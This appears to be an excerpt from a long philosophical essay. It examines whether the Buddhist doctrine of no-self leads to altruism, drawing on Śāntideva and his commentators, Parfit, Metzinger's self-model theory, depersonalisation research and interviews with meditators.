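The Indian commentator Prajñākaramati illustrates the first step with a line of ants, which looks like a single thread but consists only of ants. Steps 1 to 4 only take a reason away. Only step 5 gives anyone a reason to act, and Śāntideva supports it only by appealing to general agreement. Step 6 also requires the assumption that ownership was the only difference between sufferings that could matter. But sufferings without owners still occur in separate causal streams, and a selfish person may care about that.

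Step 4 applies to partiality toward loved ones as well as to selfishness. If the fact that a pain is mine gives no reason to treat it differently, neither does the fact that it is my daughter's. A parent who accepted the argument would have no more reason to comfort their own child than any other child who was equally upset and equally near. If followed strictly, the argument supports impartial care and leaves attachment to particular people without a justification.

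Śāntideva's argument also conflicts with the doctrine of his own school. It treats pains as ultimately real and persons as a mere convention, as does the Abhidharma, an older scholastic system in which only momentary physical and mental events ultimately exist. But Śāntideva belonged to Madhyamaka, the school that follows Nāgārjuna and holds that nothing ultimately exists, including pain. Priest and colleagues point out that if merely conventional things didn't matter, then on the Madhyamaka view suffering wouldn't matter either.

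The fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator Gyaltsab Darma Rinchen read the passage in a way that avoids the problem. He argued that suffering is bad in itself, so it gives a reason for action wherever it occurs. All beings are alike in wanting happiness, so no one's own suffering is special. Priest and colleagues object that the first premise begs the question, because "suffering is bad in itself" already means that suffering is bad no matter whose it is. Gyaltsab's version also hardly needs no-self, since a Christian who believed in immortal souls could accept every step. If Tibetan monks learned to care for strangers through this argument, their care never depended on their view of the self, so it is unsurprising that they kept caring while rejecting the self.

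The poem may combine two strategies. The oldest version yet found is much shorter, and the verses arguing that suffering has no owner appear to be later additions. In the older text, a hand protects a foot because both belong to one body, and people should protect each other because they belong to one world. The bodhisattva learns to identify with another person's body. According to Priest and colleagues, the later editor argues instead that identifying with a self is the ethical mistake. Someone who follows the older verses keeps a self and extends it to more bodies, without changing any belief about what exists. Indian and Tibetan commentators treated the text as a single work, so a monk who trained on it would have practised both strategies, and his kindness could come from either.

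### Williams on suffering without sufferers

Williams (1998), in *Altruism and Reality*, argued that Śāntideva's reasoning works only if he denies that persons exist by everyday convention as well as ultimately, and that this would ruin the way of life he recommends. Williams's central point, quoted in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* (Harris 2011), is that he can put himself first as long as he can tell himself apart from someone else, which ordinary conventions let him do. People can therefore go on being selfish if Śāntideva keeps those conventions, but without them a bodhisattva couldn't tell who is in pain and so couldn't help anybody.

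Williams also denied that there could be pain without someone who feels it, because he took pain to be a state that a subject is in or a change that a subject undergoes. On this view, if there were no subjects, there would be no pain to prevent. That would remove the reason for prudence as well as the reason for concern for others, as in the last row of the painkiller table.

The point about Archibald is weaker than it looks, because being able to draw a distinction doesn't make it a good reason. Harris discusses Barbra Clayton, another scholar of Śāntideva, who compares his argument to arguments against discrimination. An employer can tell applicants apart by their surnames and still have to justify hiring only one family. Śāntideva can likewise admit that he and Archibald are conventionally different people and ask why that difference should decide who gets help. But a selfish person can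 answer that one of these streams of events is the one they are in.

In another reply to Williams, *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, Wetlesen (2002) objects that Williams assumes a conventional person must be an individual. Harris describes Wetlesen's alternative as a holistic self that includes the selves of others. This reading fits the older verses about the hand and the foot, but Harris finds no support for it in the verses on ownerless suffering. It would also make Śāntideva a poor example of someone who rejects the self, because someone who cares for others as parts of themselves still has a self to care about.

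### Siderits on persons as a useful convention

The fullest defence of the argument is *The Reality of Altruism* (Siderits 2000), a review of Williams's book. Siderits accepts that persons exist conventionally and asks why people adopted the convention. He points out that children have to learn it. A small child who hears "You'll be sorry tomorrow" does not care about whoever will be sorry tomorrow. Parents teach the child to expect that pain as its own. This prevents a good deal of suffering, because each stage of the causal stream we call a person is usually best placed to look after the later stages, for example by flossing now to prevent sore gums in ten years.

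Siderits calls this an accident of location. Someone who can floss today can often also relieve pain in another stream, and the reason for flossing applies there too. On this view, Śāntideva's meditations complete an education that stops in childhood, which is too early. A bodhisattva can still use names to find out who is in pain, which answers half of Williams's objection.

Siderits agrees with Williams that, conventionally, every pain has someone who feels it, but holds that ultimately there are pains and no subjects. He thinks two of Williams's claims about pain conflict. Williams says that hurting is the intrinsic nature of pain, and also that pain must belong to an organism because of its effects on the organism, such as seizing its attention and driving it to stop the pain. If those effects are what make something a pain, then different physical states could have them in a human, a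 bat and a robot. How the pain feels would then depend on further facts about each of them, and pain would have no intrinsic nature. This is a good reply to Williams, but it doesn't show that pains can exist without subjects.

Williams also suspected that the reasoning is circular. Causal links run between people as well as within them. One person's sneeze can make another jump, for example, so it is hard to say which events form one person without already knowing what a person is. Siderits suggests grouping events so that they have as many causal connections as possible. The sneezer's nose and feeling of relief go on affecting each other, while the startled listener's ear soon leaves the room, along with the hand that dropped a cup. Siderits justifies this grouping on the grounds that such groups can examine and correct themselves, which reduces suffering overall. He therefore relies on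 the badness of suffering to explain both why there are persons and why concern should not stop at the boundaries between them. Anyone who doubts that ownerless suffering is bad will reject both explanations.

Williams also worried, more practically, that a helper who acts because impersonal pain is bad may seem cold to the people being helped. Critics of consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best results, make the same complaint about friendship and love. Siderits (2015) answers it with "ironic engagement", the subject of a chapter in *Personal Identity and Buddhist Philosophy*. Hanner (2018), in *Buddhism as Reductionism*, describes an ironically engaged person as someone who commits fully to their friendships and projects while knowing that persons don't ultimately exist, and who understands that these attachments are worth having because they increase overall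 happiness.

A father who lived like this would love his daughter as other fathers do, and might explain that children suffer less when particular adults are devoted to them. From outside, he would be hard to distinguish from a person who, in Wei Dai's sense, has only patched the old picture. The two should behave differently when his devotion is very bad for other people, because at some point the ironic father ought to stop favouring his daughter, while the other father has no such reason to stop. It isn't obvious that anyone can love a child wholeheartedly and regard the love as a policy. If a father keeps checking whether his love still reduces suffering, he has already withdrawn some of it, but if he never checks, he may no longer regard it as a policy.

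### Altruism or apathy

Harris grants most of what Siderits says about conventional persons but still thinks the argument fails. If conventional identity matters, a person may put their own future first, since it is conventionally theirs. If it is only a fiction, it is unclear why anyone should care about anyone's future, including their own. Śāntideva says that one should prevent all suffering or none. He rules out "none" because nobody believes it, but the people he appeals to all have in mind suffering that belongs to somebody.

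Most people think they ought to relieve suffering when doing so isn't too demanding. Most also think, compatibly with this, that there is nothing wrong with putting their own welfare somewhat ahead of other people's. Śāntideva uses no-self to discredit the second belief but relies on the first. Harris objects that this is cherry-picking, because the first belief may depend just as much on the existence of lasting persons.

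Harris tests this by imagining a world in which suffering occurs only as isolated flashes, unconnected to any other mental event, and reports having no intuition that anyone ought to prevent the suffering. Other people may well have that intuition, particularly if they picture each flash as agony, but they may be picturing somebody in agony without meaning to. Harris also considers whether ownerless pain would be bad at all, since some marathon runners relish an exhaustion that would make most people miserable. He doesn't press this doubt, because a moment of deep depression seems bad however one interprets it.

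According to Harris, John Pettit, another critic of Williams, held that Śāntideva's real target is the innate feeling of "I" rather than a belief in the self, and that selfishness will go when this feeling goes. Harris agrees that losing the feeling would remove the main obstacle to altruism, but a person without it would still need a motive. Somebody with no preference for themselves could care about everyone equally or about nobody. Some Buddhist schools supply the motive by teaching that people are compassionate by nature. Harris doubts that followers of Madhyamaka can say this, because they deny that anything has an intrinsic nature.

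Pettit's claim bears most directly on meditators who report a lasting loss of self. If selfishness depended on the feeling of being a self, these meditators should all become less selfish. Whether they also become kinder depends on what other motives they had, and some might stop caring what happens to anyone.

Harris doubts that Śāntideva meant the verses as a proof. They belong to a chapter on meditation, and a meditator can reflect that there is no self when attachment to self arises, and think of beings who suffer when sympathy fades. In the ninth chapter, Śāntideva says that the task of helping beings involves a delusion, which one keeps in order to relieve suffering. A bodhisattva who practises this way has already decided to relieve all suffering and uses no-self to weaken whatever gets in the way. The care therefore came before the use of no-self, as the argument about surviving values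 requires. But the bodhisattva also returns to the idea of a person whenever compassion runs low, so this is not a clear case of care surviving without that idea.

In a later essay, Harris (2018) tries to repair the argument. The philosopher Susan Wolf had replied to Parfit that reductionism, the view that a person consists only of physical and mental events and their relations, has no implications for what people ought to do. Harris thinks this reply probably works against Parfit, and would also work against Śāntideva if he did not describe elsewhere in the poem how unsatisfying ordinary life is. Harris argues that these verses strengthen Śāntideva's case. Presumably someone who agrees that ordinary pleasures disappoint and soon pass has less to lose by giving up special concern for themselves. But the argument then depends on another premise about suffering, which a person who enjoys their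 life may not accept.

### Parfit's two claims and Johnston's reply

Parfit raises similar questions in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he imagines surgeons putting each half of his brain into a new body. Both people who wake up remember his life and have his character. They can't both be him, because there are two of them, but having two such successors seems about as good as ordinary survival. Parfit concludes that people who care about surviving should care about the continuity of memory, intention and character rather than identity.

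Parfit's Extreme and Moderate Claims are about concern for oneself, but they may apply to love as well. A mother waiting for her son to come home from a war assumes that he will be the same person who left. On the Extreme Claim, she may have no reason for special concern about either his future or her own. On the Moderate Claim, special concern depends on continuity of memory and character, so it might weaken for an old friend with advanced dementia. In both cases, strangers would matter more only relative to loved ones, because concern for loved ones would have weakened.

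Parfit's own growing concern for others goes beyond both claims. He wrote that his life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his view. He still saw a difference between his life and other people's, but it was smaller. A person who stops worrying about their own death may just have more attention to spare for other people. This is also one philosopher's description of how his own theory made him feel, and it doesn't show how much his behavior changed.

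In the same book, Parfit expects never to lose his doubts completely. He compares himself to someone who looks down from a window at the top of a skyscraper and is afraid despite knowing there is no danger. His condition resembles that of Khemaka, the monk who no longer believed in a self but still had the feeling of "I am".

According to Hanner, Parfit took early Buddhist texts in 1984 to contain a version of his own view, but in 1995 he distinguished the two. He thought that persons exist and consist in more basic facts, whereas he read the Buddhists as saying that persons don't exist at all. Parfit's view treats persons like heat in Arbital's example, while the view he attributed to Buddhists treats them like caloric. This makes it less surprising that Parfit went on caring about people.

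Mark Johnston thinks even Parfit's more moderate conclusion goes too far. In *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* (1997), he argues that people care directly about themselves, their friends and their families, and that this pattern of concern is reasonable until someone gives a good reason against it. A superlative self is a soul, or some other special entity behind a person's body and mind. Johnston thinks no such thing exists and that ordinary concern never depended on it, so people who find this out should go on caring as before. He accepts that it may be reasonable to extend one's concern to both successors in a case as strange as the divided brain, but he doesn't think it follows that identity is unimportant in ordinary cases.

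Johnston's argument is about what justifies concern, which may differ from what causes it. A man who believes in ghosts has good reason to be careful on steep cellar stairs. If he stops believing in ghosts, he still has that reason, but he will probably go down more calmly. Self-concern could similarly be reasonable at a moderate strength, but much stronger than it needs to be because people feel they are something more than a body and a mind. Tsongkhapa would have agreed. So Johnston can be right that nobody has a reason to care less about themselves, even if people who lose the sense of self do care less.

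### Selves, persons and egoism

Jay Garfield thinks the feeling of being more than a body and a mind is nearly universal and does moral harm. In *Losing Ourselves* (2022), he distinguishes a self, which would be the unified owner of a body and a mind, from a person, a human being who exists through social practices and ways of talking. He argues that human beings are persons, not selves, so they can keep almost everything they say about each other, including that Nāgasena has a sister, and give up only the illusion of an owner.

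Evan Thompson, a philosopher whose work Garfield criticises in the book, reviewed it for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Garfield tries to show that everyone implicitly believes in a self by asking readers to imagine having someone else's body, and then someone else's mind. He thinks anyone who can do this must already take themselves to be separate from both. Thompson replies that what people can imagine on request doesn't show what they believed beforehand, and that the exercise may itself create the impression of a separate owner. He says Garfield would need an independently tested psychological theory of how people ordinarily experience themselves. If Thompson is right, some people may not have this illusion in the first place, and learning about no-self would change their concerns little.

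Garfield also holds that believing in a self leads to egoism. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thompson calls this preposterous, and lists Augustine, Kant, Simone Weil and Iris Murdoch among the philosophers who believed in a self and condemned egoism. These examples refute the claim that believing in a self logically requires endorsing egoism, but not the weaker claim that a strong sense of self tends to make people selfish. Weil's writings show how she thought people should act, and ordinary people who believe in a soul may still act selfishly.

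In their earlier paper, Garfield and colleagues openly state the premise that Śāntideva left to general agreement, which is that suffering is bad. They say that the Buddha assumed this, and that Buddhist ethics has nothing to offer anyone who disagrees, just as aspirin is no use to someone who loves headaches. They also report that Śāntideva and others in his tradition rejected the idea that we owe some people special regard. Someone who followed Garfield's account could presumably keep a family, since persons exist only in relationships with other persons, but would have to stop thinking that a child matters more because it is their own.

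Writing from outside Buddhism, Flanagan (2014) asks in *Buddhism and the Scientific Image* how belief in impermanence and no-self could justify compassion for everyone, or motivate it. A belief might do either without the other. Taken alone, no-self seems to fit other responses equally well. Someone who learns that everything passes could decide to help as many people as possible, or to pursue their own pleasure.

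Flanagan also suspects that meditation may induce the belief that there is no self, though meditators think they are observing a fact. Their compassion could also be induced, since their teachers usually train it.

### Predictions and missing premises

Most of these philosophers are arguing about what people have reason to do. We can derive predictions about behaviour from their arguments only by assuming that people's concerns follow the reasons they accept, though Parfit's skyscraper example suggests that they often don't. Under that assumption, someone who fully accepted no-self should change as follows.

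| Position | Self-regarding concern | Particular attachment | Impartial care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Śāntideva's argument | Falls to what one would feel for anyone | Loses its justification | Extends to everyone |
| Williams | Can stay as it was | Can stay as it was | Gains no new support |
| Siderits | Stays where it reduces suffering | Stays, with irony | Grows |
| Harris | May stay or disappear | May stay or disappear | Grows only if there is another motive |
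| Parfit's Extreme Claim | Loses its ground | May lose its ground | Gains no new support |
| Parfit's Moderate Claim | Weakens with loss of memory and character | Follows memory and character | Grows by comparison |
| Johnston | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Garfield | Shrinks to concern for one person among many | Continues without special importance | Grows |
| Flanagan | Depends on other beliefs and training | Depends on other beliefs and training | Depends on other beliefs and training |

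Measuring impartial care would not distinguish these positions well, because several of them predict that it will increase. Measuring fear of death would be more useful. Johnston's view gives people no reason to fear death less, Parfit's Moderate Claim gives them some reason, and Śāntideva's argument gives them every reason to fear their own death no more than a stranger's. Researchers have tested predictions of this kind in experiments and in the survey of Tibetan monks and nuns. Measuring attachment to particular people would distinguish Siderits's position from Śāntideva's, but only among people who have someone to be attached to, so monks would be unsuitable subjects.

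If there is no lasting self, nobody can justify favouring themselves by pointing to one. This follows without further premises, but a person can still point to their memories, their causal stream or the ordinary human being with their name. The conclusion that self-concern has no justification at all requires the further premise that only a lasting self could justify it. The Extreme Claim includes that premise, and Johnston denies it.

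To get from no-self to caring for everyone, one must also assume that suffering is bad even if nobody owns it, and that it makes no difference which mental stream it occurs in. No-self supports neither assumption, and a person who accepts no-self without them has no reason to prefer Śāntideva's altruism to apathy.

The two common beliefs that Harris describes still leave a role for no-self in the argument. A person can think that everyone's suffering is bad and still feel entitled to put their own first. If that sense of entitlement depends on believing in a lasting self, giving up the belief would remove an exception to a concern the person already had. Priest and colleagues, however, come close to saying that no-self is unnecessary in Gyaltsab's version, where the badness of all suffering comes first and the rest adds nothing.

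This is the most plausible way for no-self to make someone kinder, and it would mean that an old value had survived a change in beliefs about what exists. It works only if the old concern was for pain rather than for the person in pain, and Harris suspects it was for the person. A parent beside a child's hospital bed might not be able to say which of the two their concern is for.

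## Metzinger's self-model theory, and loss of self without Buddhist training

The object of the parent's concern may depend less on the parent's philosophy than on how a brain produces concern. Losing the feeling of being a self could damage love for a child if both rely on the same processes, but if the processes are separate, the parent could lose that feeling and still stay at the bedside. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has a detailed theory of what processes might produce the feeling of being a self. Like the Buddhists, he denies that selves exist, but he bases his argument on how brains represent things, so his theory also applies to people who have never heard of anattā.

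### How a brain produces a sense of self

*Précis*, Metzinger's (2005) summary of his book *Being No One*, starts from the idea that a conscious brain maintains a model of the world. One part of this model, the self-model, represents the organism as a whole, including its current bodily sensations, emotional state and thoughts. Signals from the senses and from inside the body constantly correct the brain's guesses about the organism's state. Whatever belongs to the self-model feels like one's own, as in "my leg" or "my idea", a quality Metzinger calls "mineness".

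Many machines also represent their own states, but Metzinger doesn't think this gives them a sense of self. A system has a sense of self only if its model of itself is also conscious and transparent. He calls a representation transparent when attention cannot reach the earlier stages of processing that produced it. Someone holding a sheet of paper sees the paper but not the brain activity that presents it, so the paper just seems to be there.

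Transparency comes in degrees. Sights and sounds are nearly always transparent, whereas deliberate thoughts are usually opaque, because people can tell that they are producing these thoughts and could be wrong. Emotions can switch between the two. Trusting a friend can feel like directly seeing that she is trustworthy. If she lets you down, you notice that your trust was only a representation of her and that it was mistaken.

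An organism with a transparent self-model has the experience of being someone, in direct contact with itself, and doesn't notice the model. Metzinger suggests that evolution favoured this because taking the self-model for a real thing prevents an infinite regress. Otherwise, a system that represented itself representing itself would have to represent that as well, and would soon use up its resources. He offers this as a hypothesis, and in 2005 he wrote that little was known about how brains might do it.

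From this, Metzinger argues that nobody ever was or had a self. Organisms exist but are not selves. Some organisms have self-models, but these are brain processes, so they are not selves either. People believe in selves because they experience being one, but a transparent self-model would produce that experience whether or not a self existed, so the experience is not evidence for one. In another summary of the theory, he stresses that the *experience* of being a self does exist.

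The argument applies only to a self that could exist on its own, has an unchanging core and cannot be divided. A philosopher who uses the word "self" for the living organism could accept every step and still say that selves exist. Metzinger also accepts that persons exist. He thinks an organism becomes a person when its self-model lets it enter relationships in which people acknowledge each other as persons. This is close to Garfield's view, and it means there are still children and friends to care about.

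### Seeing the model as a model

People who accept Metzinger's theory don't stop feeling like selves. Metzinger says that such discoveries leave the basic structure of experience unchanged, much as Tsongkhapa thought that philosophy could not remove innate self-grasping. Metzinger predicts that the sense of self would disappear if the entire self-model became opaque.

Metzinger's best illustration is the lucid dream. A lucid dreamer knows that she is dreaming and that the street and the passers-by are products of her own mind, but the self in the dream still seems real to her. Metzinger imagines a further step in which she recognises that this self is a dream character too. He finds nothing like this in ordinary waking life, because even abstract thought about oneself happens against the background of a body that feels real. He thinks some spiritual experiences and severe depersonalisation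 may come close.

An organism with an opaque self-model would still have a self-model, so it could keep track of which body was its own and which one was crying. Losing the model altogether would be worse, since Metzinger holds that a system without a coherent self-model cannot represent any relation between itself and others. Such a person could not set out to comfort someone, because they could not represent anyone as distinct from themselves. Williams raised the same difficulty about a bodhisattva who had given up even conventional persons.

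### A survey of pure awareness

In 2019, Metzinger founded a research network to look for the simplest form of conscious experience. Its working hypothesis is that people can be conscious without any sense of time, place, agency, personal history or first-person perspective. The network began by studying "pure awareness", a state that meditators describe as awareness of awareness.

*The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)* (Gamma and Metzinger, 2021) reports an online survey that ran in five languages from January to April 2020. Metzinger emailed committed meditators, who passed the link on, and the team then invited organisations through social media. Respondents who had experienced pure awareness chose one occasion and used a slider from 0 to 100 to answer 92 questions about it, including how alert they had been, whether they had thoughts and whether there was a sense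 of self. The first thousand people to answer every question could claim €50.

The team received 3,627 responses and could use 1,403. The people who gave these usable responses had a median age of 52, about 77 per cent meditated regularly, and 63 per cent answered in German. A factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, produced twelve factors that accounted for 44 per cent of the variation. One is called "Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness", and none of the twelve names refers to other people.

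Respondents could also describe an experience in their own words. *The Elephant and the Blind* (Metzinger, 2024) prints more than 500 of the 841 usable descriptions. Love is a common theme, and the index lists experiences of it on about twenty pages. It also has an entry for love "as objectless". Someone could feel love without an object while meditating and still be impatient with their children later that morning.

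The survey could not have detected this. Respondents described one remembered moment, chosen because pure awareness was especially clear in it, and were not asked how they treated other people afterwards. People who had never had the experience filled in only their personal details, so they can't serve as a comparison group.

Many respondents had also evidently taken up Buddhist meditation without identifying as Buddhist, so they are less independent of Buddhism than they look. Only 23 per cent gave their religion as Buddhist, while 46 per cent called themselves spiritual but not religious or not affiliated. But 44 per cent practised Vipassana and 35 per cent Zen, both Buddhist forms of meditation, and 28 per cent practised loving-kindness meditation.

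### Who was there to report it?

Metzinger noticed early on that a person who says "there was no self" is reporting from their own memory, and so seems to presuppose the self they deny. He calls this a performative self-contradiction. For example, a seventeen-year-old who had taken 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic, wrote that he had not been himself or anything else, and that the darkness had felt like more of a something than he did. Yet somebody noticed the darkness and later remembered it as something that had happened to him.

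The philosopher Sascha Fink argues that the contradiction depends on three assumptions: each person has only one system for referring to themselves, this system always produces a feeling of self when it is active, and the feeling really stopped. If all three are true, nothing could have marked the experience as "mine" while it was happening, but the person could still have added that label when recalling it. People do sometimes insert themselves into memories, and may remember knocking over a lamp that someone else broke. But if memory can add a self, neither the person nor a researcher can tell a selfless experience from an ordinary one that memory has altered. Fink concludes that total loss of self may happen, but that nobody can establish it by reporting it.

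Giving up one or another of these assumptions removes the contradiction. It also changes what the person's continuing kindness would be evidence for.

| What happened to the person | What it would mean if they still care for others |
|---|---|
| They lost one of several kinds of self-awareness | Care does not need that kind |
| Their self seemed to expand until it included everything | They may be caring for others as parts of themselves |
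| They found that they had never felt like a self in the first place | Care never depended on such a feeling |
| They lost the sense of self entirely | Care does not need it at all, but no report could confirm the loss |

Fink thinks expansion is the most likely explanation and suggests why people might describe it as a loss. Someone absorbed in the veins of a leaf, without noticing their sense of self spreading outwards, later looks for it in the usual place and finds nothing, whereas someone who notices it spreading says they became one with everything. If Fink is right, these people resemble the bodhisattva of Śāntideva's older verses, who protects others as a hand protects a foot, and they have not rejected the self in the sense the argument about surviving values requires.

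*Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* (Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues, 2018) favours the view that there are several kinds of self-awareness. It distinguishes narrative aspects, such as personal memories, thoughts about oneself and imagining one's future, from bodily aspects that depend on combining information from different senses. Drugs and different styles of meditation may affect these differently, so a meditator could stop thinking about her life story and still sense where her feet are.

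Fink objects that this view multiplies selves unnecessarily and has to explain why people normally feel like one self rather than several. That demand is fair, but it matters little if one kind of self can be disrupted while another stays intact. Depersonalisation seems to be such a case, because people with it feel estranged from their bodies but still worry a great deal about themselves.

### Awakening as the loss of a concept

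The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a more specific proposal about what long-term meditators lose. His LessWrong essay *Awakening / Enlightenment / PNSE* (2024) discusses a family of lasting states that people call awakening or enlightenment. PNSE stands for "persistent non-symbolic experience", a researcher's neutral label for these states. Byrnes says he has meditated for only a few hours in total, relies on books by teachers and on published interviews, and expresses low confidence throughout.

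On this account, the brain learns to predict everything it encounters, including its own activity. But it cannot predict its next thought or decision very well, so it attributes them to an inner agent that wants things and makes them happen. Byrnes originally called this agent the homunculus, or little man, and now calls it the Active Self. It is supposed to be the ultimate cause of whatever a person does on purpose, which is why people can feel that their free will is under attack when someone says they made a choice because they were hungry.

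Byrnes proposes that awakening happens when the concept of the Active Self drops out of the brain's model. Meditators practise noticing that thoughts, even intentions to act, arise by themselves. After enough practice, the Active Self no longer seems to be doing anything, and the brain stops modelling it. Trying hard to get rid of it tends to backfire because the effort feels like something the Active Self is doing.

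Someone in this state may say that they never decide anything and that life just unfolds, but they can still be motivated to do demanding work. The meditation teacher Daniel Ingram wrote a 600-page book while in this state, and interviewers have met others with demanding careers. Byrnes explains this with an analogy. Julius Caesar believes that Jupiter makes lightning, so if a time traveller told him that Jupiter makes no lightning, he would think there isn't any. But lightning happens without Jupiter. Similarly, the Active Self is a mistaken explanation for motivation that the brain produces in other ways.

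The same reasoning applies to kindness. Suppose a woman visits a sick friend every week and says she does it because she wants to. If Byrnes is right, her visits always had other causes, perhaps affection, habit and the memory of her friend's face. She would presumably keep visiting after her sense of an "I" disappeared, because her care never depended on that concept. In Wei Dai's terms, she would have lost a basic item in her picture of the world without needing to translate any values.

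This gives no reason to expect awakening to make people kinder. Byrnes wrote in reply to a reader that he assumes by default that awakened people are about as kind or unkind as anyone else.

The essay also describes a way attachment might weaken. If a friend emails to say she has news about her health and needs to talk, your anxiety makes you think she is seriously ill, and this thought keeps the anxiety going. You may also become anxious about being anxious. Byrnes argues that awakening directly breaks only this second loop, because that loop needs the Active Self to connect awareness with the body and its feelings. Worry about the friend can continue, though it may fade somewhat as the anxiety about being anxious fades.

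That could be a loss for the friend. Anxiety is unpleasant, but it makes people attend to problems they would rather not think about. Someone less anxious might love her just as much but forget to ring. In November 2026, Byrnes added a note calling the second half of the essay, which includes this argument, "kinda wrong" and promising a new version, so the mechanism is uncertain. The possibility is still worth checking, because the friend would notice a change that a questionnaire about compassion would miss.

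### Does care depend on the self-model?

Metzinger writes that a transparent self-model makes a system "maximally egotistic". He means that the system constantly takes its own existence as a coherent individual for granted and acts accordingly, so the phrase applies to generous people as much as to selfish ones. His claim still suggests that people would become less concerned for themselves as their self-model becomes opaque. Byrnes would expect most of their motives to stay the same, and neither theory implies that they must care less for others.

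But some components of care probably use the self-model. To comfort a frightened child, an adult has to notice the fear, feel something about it, know that it is the child's and want it to stop. Knowing whose fear it is requires a boundary between self and other. Feeling something about it may depend on the adult's own body, and Metzinger counts bodily sensations and emotions among the contents of the self-model. So an adult who had lost only the running story of their life might comfort the child as well as before. One who felt detached from their own body might feel nothing about the child's fear and have to work out what to do.

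Brain scans have not settled which components overlap. Millière and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 78 imaging studies of meditation. Concentrating on one object was associated with less activity in two regions of the default mode network, a set of areas that are active when people reflect on themselves, remember or daydream. Loving-kindness meditation was associated with more activity in one of those two regions, the inferior parietal lobule, and in areas that process bodily feeling. Kindness might therefore use part of the network that concentration makes less active. However, another study found weaker connections within the same network during loving-kindness meditation, and each of these regions has many other functions.

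People who lose part of their sense of self without training in compassion offer a more direct test. If caring for others depends on the part they lost, they should care less.

### Depersonalisation

Depersonalisation is a distressing condition in which people feel unreal or detached from their own thoughts, feelings and body. The review *Neurovisceral phenotypes in the expression of psychiatric symptoms* gives a lifetime prevalence of 74 per cent for mild episodes and 1 to 2 per cent for the chronic disorder. It describes depersonalisation as a defence against overwhelming threat.

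Chronic patients usually complain of emotional numbness as well. *Emotional Experience and Awareness of Self*, an article on brain-imaging studies of the disorder, reports that clinicians very rarely meet a patient who does not describe it. *How Do You Feel when You Can't Feel Your Body?* quotes a patient who felt like "an empty, lifeless shell" and walked through a world they recognised but could not feel. The same article reports that patients find unpleasant pictures less emotional or less arousing than other people do.

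Their bodies often react less too. The review of psychiatric symptoms describes two patients with panic disorder who happened to become depersonalised while researchers were recording their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress. Both were highly aroused until depersonalisation set in. Then their skin conductance fell sharply and its usual fluctuations stopped. Two patients is a very small sample, but differences in personality cannot explain a change within the same person.

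Comparisons between groups are harder to interpret, since depersonalised patients are often depressed and anxious. To address this, Michal, Koechel and colleagues (2013), in *Depersonalization Disorder*, compared 22 patients with 15 other patients who were about equally depressed and anxious. They measured bodily responses to emotional sounds and tested whether mindful breathing, a common meditation exercise, changed those responses or the depersonalisation. They describe the disorder as a disconnection between how patients evaluate emotional material and how their bodies respond to it. If that is correct, these patients' ratings of how much a scream affected them may be a poor guide to its effect, and a low rating doesn't rule out a bodily response.

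Evidence about empathy comes mostly from the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire on which patients score lower than other people. *How Do You Feel when You Can't Feel Your Body?* attributes most of the difference to items about using social skills spontaneously and understanding people intuitively. Someone can be bad at both and still want others to be well. Patients who feel numb about everything may also underrate their own sympathy, just as they say they can't feel love for a family they continue to look after. These studies measured feelings, ratings and bodily arousal, so they don't show whether patients are less likely to help a stranger.

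An observer might not notice the difference. Elyn Saks, a law professor who has schizophrenia, describes in her memoir a moment when her mind felt like a sand castle sliding away in the surf. She was with her father, who saw nothing unusual.

Depersonalised patients show that a weakened sense of self is not enough to make someone warm or serene. They have lost much of the feeling that their thoughts and bodies are their own, but they are frightened, want the condition to end and go to doctors about it. They still care about what happens to themselves, whereas Pettit, according to Harris, thought that selfishness would disappear along with the feeling of "I".

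It is less clear that losing the sense of self numbs them. The numbness could come first, with people feeling unreal because their bodies have stopped responding. Or a reaction to threat could cause both. A meditator who keeps every bodily feeling and loses only the impression of owning it may have little in common with them.

### Psychedelics, training and interpretation

Psychedelic drugs can dissolve the sense of self within an hour in people who have never meditated. Millière and colleagues say this happens mainly at high doses, when people typically report losing both their sense of self and the boundary between themselves and the world, often with a feeling of unity. They warn against confusing this temporary state with selflessness as a trait, though they see preliminary evidence that the two may be correlated.

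A correlation between loss of self and care for others would be hard to interpret, because people who seek out an experience of unity may already have valued connection with others. Giving half of the volunteers a placebo deals with that problem, but anyone whose self has just dissolved knows that they did not get the placebo. If they have heard that psychedelics make people loving, they may describe themselves as more loving, and perhaps act more lovingly for a week or two. At these doses, the drug can also bring on intense joy or terror, either of which might change how someone treats other people.

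A better study would measure helping before the drug and several months after it, and include reports from friends or colleagues who did not know what the person had taken. It would compare volunteers who lost the sense of self with others who took the same dose and did not. It would also need a choice like the one missing from the painkiller example, since someone who gives away more money after taking the drug may just care less about money.

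The drug reports suggest that the effect of losing the sense of self depends heavily on how people understand what has happened to them. The seventeen-year-old on 5-MeO-DMT concluded that he was dead, but another person might lose the same boundaries and feel at one with the universe. People get these interpretations from those in the room, what they have read and whatever they were attending to at the time, rather than from the loss itself.

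Monks learn how to interpret the loss of self years in advance, from teachers who also train them in kindness. Patients with depersonalisation generally have no such preparation, and they regard the change as something wrong with their experience, not as a discovery about the world. So when a monk calmly says that his thoughts are not his own, and a patient says the same in a panic, the monk's training might explain the difference. But the two also differ in what caused the experience, whether they wanted it, and how much they can still feel.

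To find out what the training contributes, researchers would need to study people who learned to meditate without any instruction in compassion and then permanently lost the sense of self. They would also need to interview these people's spouses and children, because someone who feels boundless love but forgets to call a sick friend is unlikely to report the lapse.

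## Interviews with meditators whose sense of self changed

The closest available evidence comes from long interviews with meditators, mostly in the West. Many of the meditators had some training in compassion, and the interviewers seldom spoke to their families. But the meditators described their changed sense of self in detail, and some reported unwanted losses, including losing feeling for people they loved.

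### Meditators with difficult experiences

Between 2010 and 2016, a team led from Brown University interviewed Western Buddhists about rarely discussed effects of meditation. In *The varieties of contemplative experience*, Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues (2017) report on 60 practitioners: 20 from Zen, 20 from Tibetan traditions and 20 from Theravāda, the form of Buddhism based on the Pali canon. To take part, people had to describe an experience that was challenging or came with significant physical or psychological changes. The team excluded four people who reported no challenges. Few participants were beginners; 43 per cent had meditated for more than 10,000 hours, and 60 per cent taught meditation.

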